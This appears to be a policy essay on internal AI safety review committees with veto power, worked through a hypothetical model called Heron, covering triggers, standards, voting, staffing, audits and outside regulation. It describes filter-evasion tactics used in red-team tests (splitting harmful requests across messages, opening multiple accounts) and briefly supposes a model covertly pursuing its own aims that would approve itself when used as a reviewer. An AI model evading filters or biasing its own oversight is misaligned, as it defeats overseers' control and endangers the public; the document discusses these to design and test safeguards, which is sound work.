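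### How to measure a veto's effect

A developer could separate these causes with an experiment on its lower-risk releases, such as small models and new features. Before a team starts its safety file, a random draw would decide whether a refusal by the review body would be binding or advisory. The team would know the result but the reviewers would not, so that they would judge both groups equally strictly. Dangerous models would stay out of the experiment and always face a binding review.

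Outside experts would score each file without knowing its group or date. They could record:

- the share of important claims that the team tested on the version it planned to release
- the effort that went into elicitation, and whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped
- the share of registered tests with a reported result
- the number of specific doubts, and whether each has an answer
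- how many deliberately planted faults the team's tests detect

They should score the file twice, when it arrives and when the review ends. The first score shows whether the threat of refusal changed how the team prepared. The difference between the two shows what the review added, which is the part Kolter described. The developer should also record delays and abandoned releases, since a veto that improves the files by discouraging most applications might not be worth having.

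Suppose that for half of all files, teams test the main claims on the final version, and the developer wants to detect a rise to three quarters. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the experiment would need about 58 releases in each group. No developer launches that many major models, which is another reason to use small releases. Teams might also prepare every file as if the review were binding, because they reuse the same tests. That would make the veto look less effective than it is, but assigning whole teams to one group for several months would reduce the problem.

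Without an experiment, researchers could compare a developer that adopts a veto with others that don't:

effect = (change at the developer with the veto) − (average change at the others)

If the share of claims tested on the final version rises from 40% to 75% at the first developer and from 40% to 60% at the others, the estimate is 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points. Subtracting the others' improvement removes the effect of anything that affects all the developers equally, such as a new law, but not the effect of an incident at one company. Researchers should therefore score files from at least a year before the veto, to check that the developers were improving at similar rates, and treat files written after a major incident separately.

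At OpenAI, the most useful period to study runs from the restructuring in October 2025 to the disclosure of the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, but it also applied to OpenAI's large American competitors. The file on GPT-5.3-Codex, released during this period, would be a good place to start because a complaint alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law with that release. OpenAI disputes this.

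A single developer with a veto can't settle the question, because if six developers were equally likely to improve the most, the one with the veto would come first by luck one time in six. Studying the committee's records would be easier and could answer some of the questions that Kolter left open. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee delayed models. OpenAI could also disclose what evidence was missing each time and how staff responded.

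## How a review body with a veto would work inside an AI developer

The company that makes Heron wants a committee whose vetoes will change how its teams test models. It has to decide which models the committee sees, how much evidence is enough, who votes, and who can overrule the committee. Nobody has tested a complete design, so the case for each part rests on theory, experience in older industries, and a few recent experiments at AI companies.

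### Which events trigger a review

Reviewing only public releases would take the least work, but it would leave out internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If every change needed a full review, the committee would soon have time only to skim the files. The company could instead ask for more evidence as more people and systems gain access to the model.

| Event | What the team submits | Who decides |
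|---|---|---|
| A large training run begins | Planned tests, pass marks and reasons to stop the run | Two committee members |
| Staff outside the training team start using the model | A short safety case covering the model's permissions and monitoring | The full committee |
| The company releases the model or publishes its weights | A full safety case | The full committee |
| The model gets new training, tools or users | A comparison with the last approved version | A staff reviewer, who can pass it to the committee |

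Stix and colleagues point out that a model used inside the company may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. They recommend two new bodies for internal use, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team. Specialists in these bodies would learn more about internal use, but they and the reviewers of public use might each assume that the other group had checked the filter. Heron's company keeps a single committee and gives it staff to monitor internal use.

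Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. An internal committee could review the model during such a pause without adding further delay.

### When the standard is fixed

The committee sets Heron's standard in January, months before the launch, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results. The standard is specific to Heron because a single standard for every model, though simpler, would be too strict for some and too lax for others. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* borrows three criteria from car engineering: how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and how well anyone could control the situation. Heron does badly on severity and exposure, because a biological weapon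 could kill thousands of people and anyone can buy access to the service. It does better on control, because the company can switch the service off. If the company planned to publish the weights, the standard would have to be stricter.

The committee requires 95% confidence that no more than 2% of skilled, determined users would get usable help with a weapon in a day of trying. If the true rate were 2%, 150 one-day attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.98^150 ≈ 0.048), so 150 attempts without a success would meet the standard.

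The committee can raise the standard later only to deal with a new danger or correct a mistake, and it must explain the change in writing. OpenAI's committee has more freedom because it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). This power protects the public from a badly written standard but makes refusals harder for teams to predict.

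### Who sits, who appoints them and how they vote

The committee needs people who can find faults in an evaluation and who lose nothing by reporting them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets both requirements for outside evaluators and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company, as employees usually do. A reviewer with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if her refusal lowered the share price by 5%. The company could pay reviewers in cash instead of shares, though some good engineers would then turn the job down.

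Heron's committee has two employees who know the company's tests and security, a safety engineer from another industry, and two part-time outsiders. None of them reports to the product head, and the employees exchange their shares for cash when they join. A permanent staff of reviewers examines the files, and the five members decide.

If the chief executive appointed the members, she could choose people who know the company well, but she could also choose people who rarely object. If someone independent chose them instead, somebody would still have to appoint that person. Anthropic's founders, for example, helped select the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing so few people for such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

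At Heron, the independent directors appoint each member for a single three-year term. Only the directors can remove a member, and they must give written reasons. Members don't have to please the directors to win a second term, but the committee regularly loses people who have just learned the job.

The number of votes needed for approval affects how often the body approves flawed files and how often it rejects sound ones. Suppose each member, judging independently, would approve a flawed file 30% of the time and reject a sound one 20% of the time.

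| Votes needed to approve | Flawed files approved | Sound files refused |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 67% |

Heron's charter requires four votes to approve models that could cause severe harm and three for the rest, because a sound file that the committee refuses can come back in two weeks, while a flawed one that it approves may cause a disaster. Real members influence one another and share blind spots, so the stricter rules are less protective than they appear in the table. Heron's members therefore read each file alone, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did, and write down a provisional vote before they meet.

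### What the reviewers can see

The access Anthropic gives METR is a useful minimum for a review body. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

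An internal body can see more than an external one because its members are already bound to keep the company's secrets. Heron's reviewers can query the current model, with and without its filter, and read the logs of every test, including failed and abandoned runs. They can interview any engineer without a manager present. They may see customer conversations only when investigating a specific case of suspected misuse, and someone outside the committee approves each request.

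Wide access creates a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The paper suggests recording every file that a reviewer opens. Heron's company also records the files that committee members open. The security team keeps this record, so the product head can't use it to find out which engineers have been talking to the committee.

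### Written reasons, conditions and overrides

The committee sends its reasons and any dissent to every product team within two days of a decision. It explains approvals as well as refusals, because later reviewers need to know what the committee relied on.

An approval covers one version of the model, one set of safeguards and one group of users. It expires after 90 days or when any of these changes. With a short expiry, the committee catches more problems but has more paperwork, so it may renew an approval based on a two-page statement if nothing has changed. A named person checks each condition of the approval.

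Only the independent directors can override a refusal. The chief executive can ask them to but has no vote. The directors record who voted for the override and why, and the company reports the override to an outside body within a week.

Anthropic's policy already requires something similar in one situation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to proceed partly on the basis of marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. It is less clear who makes the final decision on other releases. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for deferring to the board.

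Override reports would naturally go to a regulator, but few regulators employ people who can judge a safety case. An evaluator inside the company could receive the reports instead. CNA reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices but cannot veto them. METR could therefore presumably make an override public.

Even a well-drafted rule can fail if staff and investors side with the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later and most of the directors who had removed him left. The directors had the formal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so this was not a failed safety veto. Refusing one release is a much smaller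 demand on employees and investors than removing a chief executive, and they may accept a major refusal more easily if they have already lived with a few minor ones.

### One submission from start to finish

Heron's product team submits its file on a Monday, for a launch on the Thursday of the third week. The team claims that the filter keeps Heron within the 2% limit. In an automated test, the filter let through 20 of 2,000 harmful requests, or 1%. The service suspends an account after its first blocked request, so the team assumes that each user gets one try. It argues that this calculation makes the 150 attempts unnecessary, and has not commissioned them.

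Three staff reviewers examine the file. The first compares version numbers and finds that the team tested a copy of Heron from six weeks earlier. The second opens ten accounts in an hour, which would give a user ten tries. If each try has a 1% chance of getting a harmful request past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%. The third searches the test logs and finds a run missing from the file, in which testers split each harmful request across several innocent-looking messages and the filter missed 9 of 100 requests. A user with ten accounts using this method would succeed about 61% of the time.

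On Thursday the committee votes five to none against approval and sends this letter:

> We refuse the release of Heron because the file does not show that the filter meets the January standard. We have not concluded that the current version of Heron is dangerous. First, you tested a version that is six weeks old. Repeat the automated test on the current one. Second, you assume that a user has one account. Show what a user with ten accounts can achieve. Third, you left out a run in which 9 of 100 split requests got through. Explain why, and show that the filter now stops such requests. After any repairs, commission the 150 one-day attempts by skilled outsiders that the standard requires. We have not finished reading the file and will send any further objections by next Friday. We will decide within three working days of your new submission. You may appeal to the independent directors.

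The product team repeats the automated test that afternoon. The current Heron lets through 22 of 2,000 requests, almost the same as before, which resolves the first doubt. The split requests are a real problem, and 12 of 100 now get through. The engineer who ran the earlier test says he considered it an experiment, not part of the evaluation. The engineers change the filter to read whole conversations, and the service starts asking for a payment card and suspends all accounts that share one. The new filter also blocks 2% of harmless biology questions, up from 0.5%, which the product head dislikes but accepts.

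The company then hires 15 outside testers for ten working days. None of their 150 attempts succeeds, and the team resubmits the file on the Friday of the fourth week.

The second vote is three to two for a public release, one short of the four votes that Heron needs. The two dissenters point out that only 15 people made the 150 attempts. If success depends mainly on a person's skill, the results are closer to 15 independent attempts than to 150, and 15 failures are compatible with as many as 18% of skilled people succeeding. The January standard didn't specify how many people should take part.

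The product head complains that she has done what the committee asked. She has a point, but the dissenters are also right about the statistics. That Thursday, two weeks after the planned launch, the committee unanimously approves access for 200 vetted customers. It records the gap in the standard as its own mistake and pays from its own budget for 150 new people to spend one day each trying to get past the filter. If none of them succeeds, the public release goes ahead without another vote. None does, and Heron opens to everyone four weeks late.

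About half of that delay was the committee's fault. A refusal over weak evidence also made the team repeat the automated test unnecessarily, but that took only an afternoon. The omitted run mattered most, and the reviewers could not have found it in the file.

### How many reviewers it takes

The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, or roughly 17 weeks of work for one person, and covered one round on one argument. A developer would need about six full-time reviewers to finish it in three weeks. A release like Heron might need four such arguments, for instance on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI research, which would take about 23 reviewers over the same three weeks.

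| Time allowed | Reviewers for one argument | Reviewers for four arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8.7 | 34.7 |
| 3 weeks | 5.8 | 23.2 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 5.4 |

The table assumes that work divides neatly among more people, which it rarely does. The DeepMind team also had three months to think and argue, and it leaves open whether a review could be faster and how many rounds one would need. Heron needed two rounds. If a second round takes half as much work as the first, reviewing four arguments takes 24 person-months, or about 35 reviewers for three weeks.

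These reviewers' workload would depend on how often the developer releases a model. Gomez and colleagues cite an older estimate of one major release about every 110 days. At that rate, 23 reviewers would be busy for three weeks in every 16, while four or five people could do the same work if it were spread evenly. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about three weeks after GPT-6 Astra, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. If each of the three models needed four new arguments, the reviews would take 48 person-months. If Sol and Luna could each reuse three quarters of Astra's safety case, the reviews would take 24.

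Money is probably not the main obstacle, since 23 reviewers would cost $11.5 million a year at an assumed $500,000 each. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related work, so a large developer could also find the people. Few of them will have reviewed a safety case before, but some members of the DeepMind team hadn't either.

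Starting the review earlier reduces the peak workload. If reviewers examine the hazards and the test plan during training, and so complete 60% of the work before the final file arrives, nine people can finish four arguments in three weeks. Reviewers who helped improve a plan may become attached to it, so different people should judge the results. A longer legal waiting period would also help. Entrepreneur reports that Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop a more powerful one.

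#### Using AI to review AI

AI systems can compare version numbers, count runs in a log and look for claims without evidence much faster than people can. If such checks make up half of a review and AI does 80% of them, the reviewers' work falls by 40%, and reviewing four arguments takes 14 people instead of 23.

The risk is greatest when the AI reviewer is the model under review or a closely related one. A model that covertly pursues its own aims would have a reason to approve itself, and even an honest model may overlook the same hazards as the version that helped write the file. Product teams could also keep submitting drafts to the AI reviewer until it stopped objecting, which would teach them to satisfy the reviewer and might not improve the filter.

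People may also stop checking what the AI reports. The DeepMind reviewers list automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily), alert fatigue and time pressure among the ways human oversight fails. Heron's committee therefore lets an AI reviewer raise objections but never close one. The AI reviewer is a model from another developer where security allows, and a person repeats a random tenth of its checks.

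### Objections to an internal veto

#### A rival will launch first

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had also held back some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. The company's leaders appear to have made these decisions, since none of the reports mentions a refusal by a review body.

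A routine review delays a developer less than a six-week pause. If every model spends two extra weeks in review, every launch comes two weeks later, but the time between launches stays the same. A developer with a three-month lead loses two weeks of it only once. The delays add up when each model helps to build the next. With a new generation every 110 days, a 14-day wait before each model can do research would lengthen the cycle to 124 days, resulting in about 11% fewer generations a year.

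Waiting did not seem to hurt Anthropic's share price, which closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved it. Amodei also argues that caution can spread to other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. This is his account of his own company, and a small effect on recruitment would not make up for losing a market.

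#### Colleagues will capture it

Reviewers work alongside the people whose launches they refuse, which puts pressure on them to approve. Paying reviewers in cash rather than shares, setting fixed terms and including outside members reduce this pressure but don't remove it. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for OpenAI directors who also sit on the commercial board "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A reviewer without shares may feel some of this too, because people who join an AI company usually want it to succeed. The company can't prevent this sympathy, but it can measure whether the committee still finds faults.

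#### Approval will give false assurance

Suppose 70% of submitted models are safe, and a weak committee approves all of them along with 95% of the unsafe ones. Its approval should raise an outsider's confidence that a model is safe from 70% to only 71%. A customer who reads that an independent safety committee has approved Heron will probably become much more confident than that. Homewood and colleagues warn that inaccurate compliance reviews can create the same false sense of security. The company can reduce the problem by publishing what the committee examined, what it did not, and how often it catches known faults. If it rarely catches them, the company is better off not advertising the approval.

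#### Written doubts will end up in court

A refusal letter could hurt the company in a lawsuit, but it could also help. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Under such a rule, the letter, the new tests and the second vote would be good evidence that Heron's maker had taken care.

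Companies may respond by sending every doubt through their lawyers to claim legal privilege. At Anthropic, this would also keep METR from seeing the doubts. Heron's charter requires staff to send safety objections to the committee directly, and lawyers can advise on them only afterwards.

#### The best models will stay inside

A veto over internal use stops a company from avoiding review in this way only if the committee knows when that use begins. Heron's company makes this automatic, much as OpenAI's Control Room does for research jobs, by withholding the model's login credentials for live systems until the committee approves them. The training team can still experiment in an isolated setting, though a dangerous model could do some harm even there.

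### Why not leave it to an outside body?

Unlike an internal committee, an outside body could make every developer wait, and no chief executive could dissolve it. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should require vetting before any frontier model reaches the public. Either licensed private auditors or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests models whose developers volunteer them, could do the vetting.

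Sexton acknowledges the drawbacks. Developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act. CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing, and he wants at least $100 million a year. Political interference is another danger. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Developers can't tell from such an order what evidence would have satisfied the government.

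Private auditors might be quicker and less political, but developers would pay them, so they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before launch whether a model should be released.

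In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) called for a stronger outside check, proposing that developers test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act on them. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That is a fair worry about the details of a law, but it is a weak argument against outside review, which people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success also support.

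An outside veto is better in principle for a model that could kill thousands of people, because outsiders would bear most of the harm and should not have to rely on a committee the company can abolish. In practice, an outside body sees a model late and depends on what the developer shows it. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and the two companies choose their own evaluators. An internal committee can read the log of a failed test that same afternoon and ask for changes while a model is still in training.

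An internal committee and an outside regulator can support each other. A regulator with few staff could focus on checking the committee's decisions, and the committee's refusals would be harder to override if the regulator would read the same file. Until a law creates such a regulator, an internal veto is the strongest check a developer can set up by itself, but it should not be a reason to delay the law.

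### Checking the committee

Heron's internal auditors check whether the committee follows its charter. They compare the list of models in use with the list of reviews to find any model that skipped the process. They also check who attended, when files arrived and whether anyone enforced the conditions. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Governance audits cost the least, interfere least with releases and stay valid longest, because committees change more slowly than models. But they can't show whether the committee judges models well. Gomez and colleagues also describe a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists, which would suit a company whose auditors know little about AI.

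Every 12 months an outside firm conducts a compliance review to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with an organisation that evaluates AI. The accounting firm can turn the framework into a list of specific controls, such as "the committee received the full test log", and look for evidence of each. In the more ambitious versions of the proposal, the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The researchers cite studies in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Some staff may also tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers, although others may say less because a reviewer is listening.

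Compliance with a weak framework proves little, and a company may have more than one framework. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a framework for California's law alongside the policy it already had, and that it could send regulators one document while relying on another. The outside firm should therefore check the rules that the committee actually uses.

An auditor can test reviewers' judgement more directly by adding one serious fault to a copy of a safety file, such as a wrong version number or a missing failed run, and giving it to reviewers who don't know which files have been altered. The auditor reveals the fault before any decision takes effect. If the reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults in a year, their catch rate is 70%, though with so few files the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, since the auditor has to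 think of them first. The results are most useful for comparing one year with the next, or for comparing human and AI reviewers on the same files.

The number of releases a committee refuses is a poor measure of its work, though many outsiders will ask for it. Suppose one committee refuses none of ten proposed releases, because its staff questioned drafts of the applications and six teams ran new tests before applying. Another refuses five of ten over missing signatures, and the directors override two of the refusals. The second committee has improved only the paperwork. A committee that expects the public to judge it by its refusals may also start refusing releases over trivial defects.

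Heron's company publishes the count, along with the number of files submitted and withdrawn, the new tests the committee asked for and their results, every override, and the catch rate for planted flaws. If that rate falls below half, the committee can still refuse a release on its own, but it needs an outside evaluator's agreement to approve one until the rate recovers.
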